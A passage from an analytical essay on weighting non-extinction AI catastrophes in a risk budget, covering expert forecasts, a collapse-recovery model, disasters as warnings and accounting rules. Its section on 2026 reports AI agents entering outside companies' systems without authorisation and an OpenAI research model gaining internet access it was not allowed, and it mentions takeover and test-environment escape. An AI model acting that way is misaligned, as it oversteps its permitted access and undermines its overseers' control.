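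Very small probabilities are especially hard to elicit. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), members of the public gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. An Institute employee replied, in a personal capacity, that the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants, who had firmer views and more practice with probability. Even a much smaller effect could matter. If it made the experts' extinction forecast ten times too high without changing their catastrophe forecast, the corrected ratio of catastrophe to extinction risk would be 40 instead of 4.

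The experts were not a random sample either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, and suspected that the experts who joined and stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did little to narrow the disagreement between the two groups. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. A government's estimate could therefore differ by a factor of more than 160 depending on which group it consulted.

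We also can't yet tell from the forecasters' track record which of them to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and accuracy on these questions had no clear relation to how much long-term risk a forecaster predicted.

Both groups underestimated AI, however. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Superforecasters also raised their extinction forecast from about 0.2% to 1% when asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Anyone who now thinks AGI is more likely than they did in 2022 has a reason to adjust their forecasts upwards, but it is unclear from this whether the gap between the catastrophe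 and extinction forecasts should widen or narrow.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the wave from 19 May to 10 June 2026, which included questions about AI disasters of two very different sizes.

The smaller kind of catastrophe kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and members of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

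The larger kind of catastrophe is defined, as in the 2022 tournament, as one that kills more than 10% of all people within five years. Here the Institute asked for forecasts under two scenarios for AI by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
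|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts think that by 2050 a serious AI disaster is more likely than not, but that a catastrophe on the tournament's scale has at most a 5% chance in either scenario. The chance of an AI disaster that kills 80 million people must be between 5% and 62%. A risk budget that includes mass-casualty events needs that probability, and this range is too wide to be much use.

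The published highlights include no forecast of extinction, so they can't be used to update the 4-to-1 ratio. The participants disagreed about how likely an AI disaster was to reach the 10% threshold, partly because some expected earlier warnings to lead to protective rules.

The same survey also covers one of Beckstead's political routes to lasting harm. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies become authoritarian by 2040. This forecast assumes rapid AI progress but not a disaster. To estimate a severity weight, we would need to know how much a mass-casualty event would raise that probability.

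A larger study gave more alarming figures. Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 (a Delphi study). According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the study found a one-in-five chance that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. Noetel (2026) reports in a summary of the study that the experts thought each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes.

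If the 24 risks were independent and each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 71%. The risks overlap, so the study doesn't imply a figure that high. But even one 5% risk is well above the 1% that the Institute's panel gave for 2030 under rapid AI progress. Some of the difference comes from the threshold, since a disaster that kills millions is much smaller than one that kills 800 million.

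The question format may explain some of the rest. According to MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm for each risk, assuming that organisations and governments added no new protections against AI risk. Somebody who had no idea and divided the points evenly would give the worst level 20%. People asked directly for the chance of a disaster might give a much smaller number. The format does have an advantage for risk budgets, because experts have to consider lesser harms and the worst ones together.

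### The fruit-picking model

These forecasts could settle how often AI catastrophes leave survivors, but a severity weight also requires an estimate of what the survivors have lost. The EA Forum user Arepo models this loss in the essay *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* (2025). Arepo argues that most work on collapse doesn't look past recovery, although a recovered civilisation would still have to survive its own weapons.

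Arepo defines recovery as regaining technology up to the level at which a civilisation could cause its own collapse. Success means becoming an interstellar species for much of the time the universe remains habitable. Between the two lies the time of perils. If *r* is the chance in each year that people use a technology that collapses their civilisation, and *N* is the number of dangerous years left, the chance of success is

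$$P = (1-r)^N$$

Arepo dates the present time of perils from the first nuclear explosions in 1945, about 80 years ago. In the most optimistic version, the period lasts 120 years, so 40 are left. With *r* at 0.1%, the chance of success today is 0.999 to the power of 40, or 96%.

A civilisation that rises after a collapse would have to start the 120 years again, and Arepo expects them to pass more slowly because earlier people have used the best resources. The essay compares this to an apple tree on which every civilisation picks the lowest fruit, so that the next one needs longer ladders. The model represents the effect with a friction factor *f*, which multiplies the dangerous years after each collapse. The *k*th civilisation's chance of success is then

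$$P_k = (1-r)^{N f^{\,k-1}}$$

where *N* is now the full length of the dangerous period. The severity weight of a collapse is the share of today's chance of success that it destroys. With friction of 4, the successor must survive 480 years and has a 62% chance. The loss is 96% minus 62%, and dividing this by 96% gives 0.36. Arepo tries friction of about 1.4, 4 and 16, to which we can add a case with no friction:

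| Friction | Dangerous years for the successor | Successor's chance of success | Severity weight of the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 120 | 89% | 0.08 |
| 1.4 | 170 | 84% | 0.12 |
| 4 | 480 | 62% | 0.36 |
| 16 | 1,920 | 15% | 0.85 |

Setting friction to zero separates two effects that the essay conflates, repeated danger and scarcity. Repeating 80 years of danger that we have already survived produces a weight of 0.08, even if resources are as plentiful as before. Scarcity adds only another 0.04 at a friction of 1.4, but accounts for nearly all of the weight at a friction of 16.

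In the tournament figures, lesser AI catastrophes needed an average weight of 0.22 or 0.33 to matter as much as extinction. A weight of 0.36 would meet either threshold, but 0.12 would meet neither. Comparing these weights with the thresholds is fair only if every AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity also caused a collapse. Rodriguez expected critical systems to keep working in some regions even after a pandemic that killed half of all people, so the average weight would be lower.

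### Where the numbers come from

Arepo acknowledges that the inputs are guesses. The 120 years is double Elon Musk's estimate of how long a Mars colony will take. A longer figure, 155 years, is based on a forecasting site's estimate for a self-sustaining Mars colony. The longest, 360 years, is based on the two most conservative answers from five people in the effective altruism movement.

The 0.1% annual risk is the sum of optimistic readings of published estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Less optimistic readings give 0.3%, which raises the weight of a collapse with friction of 4 from 0.36 to 0.73.

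Arepo's highest figure, 1.6%, relies on Cold War near misses. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. In the same crisis, one of three officers on a Soviet submarine refused to approve a nuclear launch that needed all three. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, declined to report an apparent American attack. Arepo takes Kennedy's lower figure, gives each submarine officer a one-in-three chance of refusing, and assumes even chances both that somebody in Petrov's place would report the attack and that his superiors would then retaliate. The chance of avoiding war through all of this is

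$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times\left(1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3\right)\times\left(1-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right)\approx 35\%$$

Spread over 80 years, this is a 1.3% chance of war per year, which Arepo raises to 1.6% to allow for other close calls and dangers. At that rate, even a collapse with no friction has a weight of 0.72.

The calculation shows that a risk well above 0.1% is not absurd. But the model uses the risk of a collapse, and a nuclear launch from one submarine might not have caused one. If the annual risk is only 0.01%, a collapse with friction of 4 has a weight of 0.04. With the essay's three estimates of *r* and the range of friction, the weight could be almost anything from 0.12 to 1.

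Friction is the most uncertain input. Arepo roughly relates its value to how much energy people get back for each unit they spend producing it. A value of 1.4 would suit survivors who can rely on nuclear power or plentiful wreckage, and 16 would suit survivors who depend on today's solar technology in a damaged climate. Arepo says the value is extremely hard to estimate even to within an order of magnitude, and thinks it could be above 16.

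### What the weights leave out

All the weights in the table assume that recovery is certain. Arepo quotes MacAskill's guess that recovery is at least 95% likely with today's natural resources and less than 90% likely once people have used up the easily reached fossil fuels. A 10% chance of never recovering raises the weight at friction of 1.4 from 0.12 to 0.21. At friction of 16, the same chance makes almost no difference because few successors would succeed anyway.

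The weights also stop at the second civilisation. If that one collapses, a third might rise, and if ours avoids a collapse now but suffers one later, it too would leave successors. We can include every later attempt by adding up the chances, with friction multiplying the dangerous years each time:

| Friction | One rebuilding, certain recovery | All later rebuildings, certain recovery | All later rebuildings, 90% chance of recovery each time |
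|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.12 | Less than 0.001 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

At low friction, the weight almost disappears if survivors always rebuild, because repeated attempts with fairly good odds are almost certain to produce a success. Nearly all of the 0.11 in the last column comes from the 10% chance that recovery fails. The main worry for someone optimistic about resources should therefore be whether people would recover at all. Someone pessimistic about resources can largely ignore later rebuildings, since those civilisations would have even less to work with.

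Arepo writes that repeated collapses would reduce the chance of success to practically nothing, even with unlimited attempts. That is true if friction is high or the annual risk is 1.6%. But if friction is 1.4, the annual risk is 0.1%, and recovery is certain, humanity has a more than 99.9% chance of eventually succeeding.

Arepo mentions that Luisa Rodriguez and the researcher Carl Shulman have informally suggested that later civilisations might find progress as easy as ours did, or easier, because they could salvage so much refined material. Arepo replies that this would help only one civilisation, and that most of the material would be gone after a few centuries of corrosion and recycling.

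That reply gives strong reason to doubt that salvage would help the fourth or fifth civilisation, but the weight of a collapse depends mostly on the second. Even so, salvage would have to help the second a great deal to reduce that weight to zero. Our civilisation has 40 dangerous years left in the model and a successor starts with 120, so friction would have to be as low as one third.

### Objections from readers

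The commenter MichaelDickens objected that the apple tree analogy describes recovery. If the low fruit is gone, rebuilding the ladders is harder, but a civilisation that has rebuilt them is as well off as before. Arepo called this a good point and said a later version might fix the problem. The objection matters because the friction factor applies only to the years after recovery. If scarcity mostly slows the return to modern technology, a period when people have no weapons that could destroy civilisation, the dangerous period that follows might be no longer than ours.

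MichaelDickens also said that the equation expresses a different argument from the prose, since a high annual risk makes repeated collapses likely even without scarcity. The essay concludes that people who care about the long-term future should treat non-extinction catastrophes almost as urgently as extinction. He thought this conclusion depended on numbers that the essay hadn't established, and he suspected that extinction was considerably more important.

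Arepo replied with a rough calculation that a 1% to 2% annual risk of a non-extinction catastrophe adds up to 20% to 35% over ten to twenty years. If each catastrophe also lowers the chance of success by 10% or more, the expected loss would be greater than what people with more conservative worries about AI expect from it. But these annual risks are near the top of the essay's range. At 0.1% a year, the risk over twenty years is 2%, and with a weight of 0.12 the expected loss is about a quarter of a percentage point, less than the 0.38% chance that the superforecasters gave of extinction from AI by 2100.

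Another commenter, Charlie_Guthmann, doubted that the annual risk and friction were independent. A society with fewer resources might have to become more sustainable, and so more careful. Or old nuclear weapons might survive the collapse and threaten people long before they rebuilt. Arepo preferred to keep the two factors separate for simplicity.

In the model, danger also builds up every year. If superintelligent AI is instead a danger each civilisation faces only once, as the forum reply to Thorstad suggested, then taking four times as long to reach it would not make it four times as dangerous. Our successors might have roughly the same odds as we do, in which case the collapse would add little to the danger, or worse odds if their institutions were harsher. In the comments, Arepo asks whether a safe outcome would settle the problem for good and whether a civilisation that built safe AI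 once would probably do so again.

### If AGI is close

Arepo concedes that the argument is irrelevant to anyone who believes that AGI will arrive in not much more than a decade, will cause extinction if it goes wrong, and will solve all our other problems if it goes well. Other catastrophes would then have little time to happen, and an AI disaster would leave no survivors whose prospects we could weigh.

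The belief about extinction repeats the "contained or total" claim, but most AI catastrophes in the tournament forecasts leave survivors. Arepo similarly notes that AI might only collapse society, by triggering a nuclear launch or shutting down communications. Someone who expects AGI within ten years could still need a severity weight for that case. But survivors of a collapse caused by AI might be less willing to build it again, and friction and annual risk could both change in ways the model doesn't cover.

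### Events that don't cause a collapse

The fruit-picking model gives weights only for collapses, so it doesn't cover the 80-million-death pandemic, which isn't one. Arepo assumes that smaller disasters merely delay progress and includes that delay in the estimate of *N*. We can estimate such a disaster's weight by treating its delay separately. If the pandemic kept humanity in the time of perils for five extra years at an annual risk of 0.1%, its weight would be 0.005.

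The pandemic might also start a collapse. A 5% chance of that would add between 0.006 and 0.04 to its weight, depending on friction. Or it might make governments more hostile to one another. If it doubled the annual risk to 0.2% for the remaining 40 years, its weight would be about 0.04, eight times the weight of the five-year delay.

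## Whether smaller disasters work as warnings

The 80-million-death pandemic had a severity weight of about 0.04 on the assumption that it doubled the annual risk. If it instead halved the risk, from 0.1% to 0.05% for the remaining 40 years, its weight would be about −0.02. Survivors might restrict dangerous research and take later threats more seriously, which could leave humanity's long-run prospects better than if there had been no attack. A government that believed this would subtract 0.04 percentage points for its 2% chance of the pandemic, lowering its total from 0.6% to 0.56%. Its budget would then allow slightly more risk from AI because of the chance that a pandemic would kill 80 million people.

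If only existential risk counts and people learn from disasters, then a smaller disaster can have a weight below zero, though this sounds perverse. People who work on existential risk call such a disaster a "warning shot". A more modest claim is that the lessons offset part of the damage, which lowers the weight, but not below zero.

### Beckstead's reply

Beckstead gives two reasons for doubting the warning-shot argument, which he had heard in conversation. First, people learn about the kind of disaster they have just been through. They still bring up the 1918 flu when they argue for better defences against pandemics, but it did much less to warn anyone about nuclear weapons, and he sees no clear reason why a deadlier flu would have done more. Second, if a catastrophe on that scale could also bring war or authoritarian rule, suffering one is an extremely harmful way to make society more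 willing to prepare for a worse event of the same type.

To see how the two reasons combine, suppose that existential risk over the next century is 10%, made up of 1 point from engineered pandemics, 6 from AI and 3 from everything else. If the lesson of the AI-designed pandemic halves the risk from engineered pandemics and changes nothing else, the total falls to 9.5% and the pandemic's weight is about −0.006. If frightened governments also rush AI systems into military use and raise the risk from AI to 7 points, the total is 10.5% and the weight is about +0.006. The rise in AI risk outweighs the halving of pandemic risk because AI makes up much more of the total.

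It is unclear what "the same type" means for AI disasters. An attack with an AI-designed pathogen would be both a biological disaster and an AI disaster. Legislators could respond by making laboratories check who orders synthetic DNA, which would do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. They could instead restrict the AI models that helped the attackers, which might help prevent one.

It is also doubtful that the 1918 flu worked as a warning even about other pandemics. It killed 50 to 100 million people, yet a century later COVID-19 revealed serious weaknesses in the world's ability to respond to a pandemic, as 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* points out. The official death toll from COVID-19 is about seven million, and many estimates are far higher.

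### How disasters change policy

Political scientists call a disaster that pushes a problem to the top of the political agenda a "focusing event", a term John Kingdon used in 1984. In his account, policy changes when a recognised problem, a ready-made solution and a favourable political mood come together, and a disaster can get a problem recognised overnight.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland made the idea precise enough to test in *After Disaster* (1997), which looked at earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects an identifiable place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. He included the word "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand which events will change anything.

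Later research is discouraging for the warning-shot argument. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reviews this research before turning to COVID-19. Most disasters bring a burst of attention, but a single event tends not to create an opportunity for change. Opportunities come more often as experience of the same problem builds up, and they close once the public and the media look elsewhere. A new law isn't proof of learning, since many laws simply send more money to existing programmes. Attention can also fail to change policy when an issue is bitterly contested. School shootings in the United States dominate the news but don't often lead to new policy, partly because each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem.

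An AI-enabled cyberattack that blacked out a country would fit Birkland's definition well, but a pandemic would not, because cases build up over weeks and officials know about them before the public does. But severity makes change more likely, and none of these researchers could study a disaster that killed anywhere near 80 million people.

### Oil, reactors, terrorism and COVID-19

The best example of a disaster that worked as a warning may be the Exxon Valdez, a tanker that spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spills for years, and the disaster led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which DeLeo and colleagues say substantially changed both prevention and response. The law lasted, but it didn't prevent a worse spill of a slightly different kind in 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon offshore well in the Gulf of Mexico released far more oil than the tanker had.

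Nuclear accidents have a more mixed record as warnings. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, American operators improved staff training, but this did not prevent a Soviet reactor from exploding at Chernobyl seven years later. Chernobyl led governments to agree on a treaty to warn one another about nuclear accidents.

Chernobyl may also have taught a lesson about a different danger, nuclear weapons, contrary to Beckstead's first reason. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that the accident had helped him imagine what a nuclear bomb would do, and in 1987 he signed a treaty with the United States that abolished a class of missiles. However, three months before the accident he had already proposed getting rid of all nuclear weapons, so it is hard to know how much Chernobyl influenced him.

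The attacks of 11 September 2001 show how a lesson about one danger can leave people less ready for another. The attacks changed aviation security worldwide, and the US government paid for equipment to deal with chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, so the response extended to worse terrorism. But Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), argues that the attacks gave no good reason to restructure emergency management, because the emergency services had coped reasonably well. Congress nevertheless moved FEMA, the federal disaster agency, into the new Department of Homeland Security and took away its work on preparedness.

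After the September 11 attacks, attention shifted from natural hazards to terrorism. When Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, the federal response was slow and confused, and a year later Congress gave FEMA its preparedness work back. Birkland acknowledges that FEMA had begun to decline before the attacks and that Katrina might have overwhelmed any agency. Still, according to the summary in Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, a study he wrote with a colleague found that the turn towards homeland security eroded disaster management more than the division of power between Washington and the states did.

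COVID-19 got Congress's attention but, at first, did very little to make it prepare for the next pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues found eleven federal laws passed in response between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package and $8.3 billion for the emergency health response. All of them dealt with the existing pandemic, by paying for tests and care, supporting businesses or loosening rules, and none tried to prevent a similar crisis. The researchers expected Congress to reform public health once the pandemic receded, but their study ends in 2020, too early to test this.

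They also describe a case in which governments prepared without a disaster. Bird flu infected people for several years in the 2000s but never became a pandemic, because the virus didn't spread easily between humans. The slow rise in cases gave American policymakers time to rethink how they organised for health emergencies and to revisit the liability laws for vaccines. If a visible danger can prompt preparation on its own, the value of a mass-casualty event as a warning is only the additional preparation it causes.

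### The AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents entered outside companies' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training or testing. These incidents are the closest thing so far to a warning shot from advanced AI.

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models in August and moved resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a yellow flag in a motor race, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He wrote that the comparison was imperfect because the companies had not formally agreed to slow down.

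In September an OpenAI research model gained internet access it wasn't supposed to have, and the company paused again, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training restarted on 1 October with the internet blocked. OpenAI had used teams of AI agents to test its defences and repaired the weaknesses they found. It also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

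The political response was slower. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to deliberately slow automated AI research. The government chose a voluntary accord with the companies instead of binding rules.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had also begun waiting 14 days after training each model before using it to develop the next, and had moved more than 100 employees to safety and related work, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

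By early December some of these changes had lasted and others had ended.

| Response | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause in training | Over |
| OpenAI's September pause | Over after 11 days, with tighter security |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model | In force until at least January |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | In force, as an experiment |
| Outside evaluators working inside companies | OpenAI had agreed to some version |
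| Legal limits on the pace of AI research | Several proposals, none of them law |

Both companies also kept releasing models. Anthropic released two on 9 November, and OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by the time of Mowshowitz's *AI #196* on 26 November. Anthropic's delay was also partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time.

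This looks much like the pattern in the research on focusing events. Several incidents occurred within a few months, which is when change is most likely, and the companies mostly fixed the weaknesses they exposed. Those fixes make it harder for an AI agent to escape a test environment, but they would do little to stop a terrorist who asks an AI model for help with a pathogen.

Some of the proposals go much further. Amodei wants the law to require tests for biological threats, cyber threats and loss of control, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies can use a powerful model to build its successor. He also wants a regulator that can block dangerous models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligent AI.

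Even an ambitious slowdown might not prevent the worst case. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) call for independent auditors to check how AI companies use their computing power, and for companies to shift much of it away from making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by a year. They say this would most likely not prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the year to set up something more durable.

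### How much 2026 can show

None of these incidents killed large numbers of people. They can show how companies and governments react to an alarming event that does limited damage, but a pandemic that killed 80 million people could lead to much stronger laws or much worse politics.

We also can't tell how much the incidents caused, because we can't observe 2026 without them. Amodei says that neither a safety incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred caused Anthropic's delay. In their statement, the employees give a different reason for wanting a slower pace, which is that companies may be close to automating AI research. OpenAI's pauses have the clearest link to the incidents, but they were short.

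The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay means much, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training starts. Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. The post accepts that the company did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Amodei thinks voluntary steps are insufficient and wants the rules in law.

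Still, the incidents led to at least some safety work and more ambitious proposals without mass casualties. This weakens the claim that the lessons of deadly disasters should count in their favor. Suppose that existential risk is 10%, that a harmless scare would reduce it to 9.7%, and that a pandemic would reduce it to 9.5%. The pandemic would then reduce the risk by 0.2 percentage points more than the scare, which is less than half of the 0.5-point reduction compared with learning nothing.

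### Secrecy, racing and emergency powers

A disaster can also lead people to hide information. After a serious AI accident, a company might hide what happened to protect itself from lawsuits, or a government might classify it. DeLeo and colleagues cite press reports that President Trump knew early in 2020 how serious COVID-19 was and played it down. If officials hide how a disaster happened, other countries can't learn from it, however many people it killed.

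OpenAI's decision to notify more than 100 organisations is evidence against this. But the companies involved in the 2026 incidents faced much less blame than a company would if its model had helped to kill millions. People responsible for a disaster also have an incentive to call it unforeseeable, because this shifts the blame from human error to bad luck.

Racing is the reaction most specific to AI. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A government that had just seen what an AI-enabled attack could do might decide, with more urgency, that it needed the most powerful AI before its rivals did. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the "race to the top" Anthropic says it wants, in which responsible firms set an example that others follow, also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

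A cautious country might not lose its lead as quickly as people fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese laboratories six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would go about six months without new American models to copy, so the gap might barely change. This argument is plausible for an orderly slowdown, but it would be harder to make to a frightened public a week after an attack.

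The emergency powers that follow a disaster may depend on which plans officials already had. Birkland uses the term "opportunistic federalism" for the way American officials have pursued their own goals with little regard for the wider consequences, and he places the reforms after 2001 in this pattern. The Bush administration created the Department of Homeland Security only under political pressure. After the system performed badly in Katrina, the federal government wrote a new national plan with almost no input from state and local emergency managers. An official who already wanted mass surveillance could similarly use an AI disaster to pursue it.

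We can put the hopeful and fearful reactions into one calculation. Suppose existential risk is 10% without the pandemic. Suppose also that the pandemic would bring a 50% chance of a lasting lesson that lowers the risk by one percentage point, and a smaller chance of a backlash that raises it by five.

| Chance of a backlash | Later existential risk | Severity weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5% | −0.006 |
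| 5% | 9.75% | −0.003 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 20% | 10.5% | +0.006 |

On these invented figures, the lesson has to be more than five times as likely as the backlash for the pandemic to improve humanity's prospects. That ratio depends entirely on the size of each effect. Someone who expects a dramatic lesson, such as a worldwide ban on the most dangerous AI research, could assign a much higher probability to backlash and still give the pandemic a negative weight.

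## Whether mass-casualty events belong in an AI risk budget

After a government has given each kind of disaster a severity weight that allows for both lessons and backlashes, it still has to decide whether to count the weighted disasters against its 1% risk budget, give them a separate budget or leave them out. The pandemic that kills 80 million people is the hardest case, because it would be one of the worst events in history but would not count at all under existential-only accounting.

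### Four accounting rules

Suppose the government sorts AI disasters into existential catastrophes (*X*), collapses (*C*) and mass-casualty events (*M*). Let *p_X*, *p_C* and *p_M* be their probabilities over the budget period, and let *T* be the total risk the government tolerates. To keep the sums simple, assume that at most one of these disasters happens.

Existential-only accounting ignores collapses and mass-casualty events and requires only that

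$$p_X \le T$$

Another rule also charges for the later existential risk that a lesser disaster adds:

$$p_X + p_C d_C + p_M d_M \le T$$

Here *d_C* is how much a collapse would raise the chance of a later existential catastrophe, and *d_M* is the same figure for a mass-casualty event. If the pandemic raises that chance from 10% to 15%, *d_M* is 0.05. This rule turns Ord's idea of existential risk factors into a budget. It still gives no weight to deaths themselves, or to a recovery that leaves the world with somewhat worse values.

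A severity-weighted sum can include those harms as well:

$$p_X + w_C\,p_C + w_M\,p_M \le T$$

The weights *w_C* and *w_M* can reflect whatever the government cares about, such as deaths, later risk or lasting damage to institutions. If both weights are zero, the sum is the same as existential-only accounting. If they equal *d_C* and *d_M*, it is the same as charging for later existential risk.

The government could also avoid adding anything up, and set a separate cap for each level of severity:

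$$p_X \le T_X, \qquad p_C \le T_C, \qquad p_M \le T_M$$

With separate caps, nobody has to agree on how many pandemics are as bad as one extinction.

### Two plans

Suppose the government must choose between two AI policies for the next ten years. Under Plan A, companies may sell capable models widely, but nobody may build the most powerful systems. Under Plan B, one closely guarded project builds the most powerful systems, and the public gets weaker models. Plan B makes it harder for terrorists to get help from AI but more likely that humans lose control of it. The probabilities in this example are invented.

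| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Collapse | 1% | 0.1% |
| Event that kills 1% of people | 10% | 1% |

The preferred plan depends on the accounting rule. In the table below, the severity-weighted sum counts only deaths. A collapse has a weight of 0.9, because it is assumed to kill 90% of people, and the smaller event has a weight of 0.01. For the rule that counts increases in later existential risk, the table assumes that a collapse adds 20 percentage points to that risk and the smaller event adds one.

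| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential-only | 0.5% | 0.9% | A |
| Existential plus later existential risk | 0.8% | 0.93% | A |
| Severity-weighted by deaths | 1.5% | 1.0% | B |
| Separate caps of 1%, 0.5% and 5% | Breaks two caps | Meets all three | B |

With 8 billion people alive, Plan A has an expected toll of 120 million deaths and Plan B 80 million. Existential-only accounting therefore favors Plan A, even though it is expected to kill 40 million more people. Its defenders would answer that Plan B adds 0.4 percentage points of existential risk, which is an expected loss of 40 trillion lives on Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives.

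The choice also changes with the weights. If the smaller event has a weight of zero, Plan A costs 0.5 plus *w_C* and Plan B costs 0.9 plus a tenth of *w_C*, in percentage points. The totals are equal when *w_C* is about 0.44, and Plan B is better above that. Any weight on the smaller event lowers the threshold:

| Weight on the event that kills 1% | Weight on collapse above which Plan B is better |
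|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.005 | 0.39 |
| 0.01 | 0.34 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 |

The weight given to the smaller event has a large effect because the probability of that event differs by nine percentage points between the two plans. Arepo's model gave a collapse weights from 0.12 to 0.85, a range that includes every threshold except the last. Two officials who agreed on every probability could therefore disagree about which plan is safer just because they disagreed about how hard it would be to rebuild.

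Counting later existential risk can also favour Plan B. If a collapse added 30 points instead of 20 and the smaller event two instead of one, Plan A would total 1.0% and Plan B 0.95%. Someone who cares only about existential catastrophe has no reason to ignore the ones that begin with a pandemic, so this rule expresses their view better than counting only direct existential catastrophes. But it is harder to apply. If an AI-run cyberattack causes a collapse in 2030 and the survivors' descendants fight a final nuclear war in 2190, the government has to decide whether that war belongs in an AI budget for the 2020s.

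Separate caps can still force the government to compare severities. If it tightened the existential cap from 1% to 0.7%, Plan B would break that cap and Plan A would still break the other two. The government would have to find a better plan or loosen a cap, and choosing which cap to loosen would require that comparison. A cap that covers only disasters short of a collapse also has a loophole, because a plan could meet it by making those disasters bad enough to count as collapses. Capping the chance of a disaster *at least* as bad as each level removes this loophole.

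### Present lives and the cost-benefit case

The most direct reason to count mass-casualty events is that they kill people who are alive now. Plan A's 10% chance of the smaller event amounts to 8 million expected deaths. Someone who believes 10^16 future lives are at stake can reply that this is still negligible, but governments don't usually make decisions that way. They already put a price on small changes in the risk of death when they regulate roads and pollution.

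In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply cost-benefit analysis to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They argue that it justifies governments spending far more on prevention than they do now, even if future generations don't matter at all. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

1. They estimate the risk, mostly from Ord's figures for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%, which is 1.85% per decade at a constant rate. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, the average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
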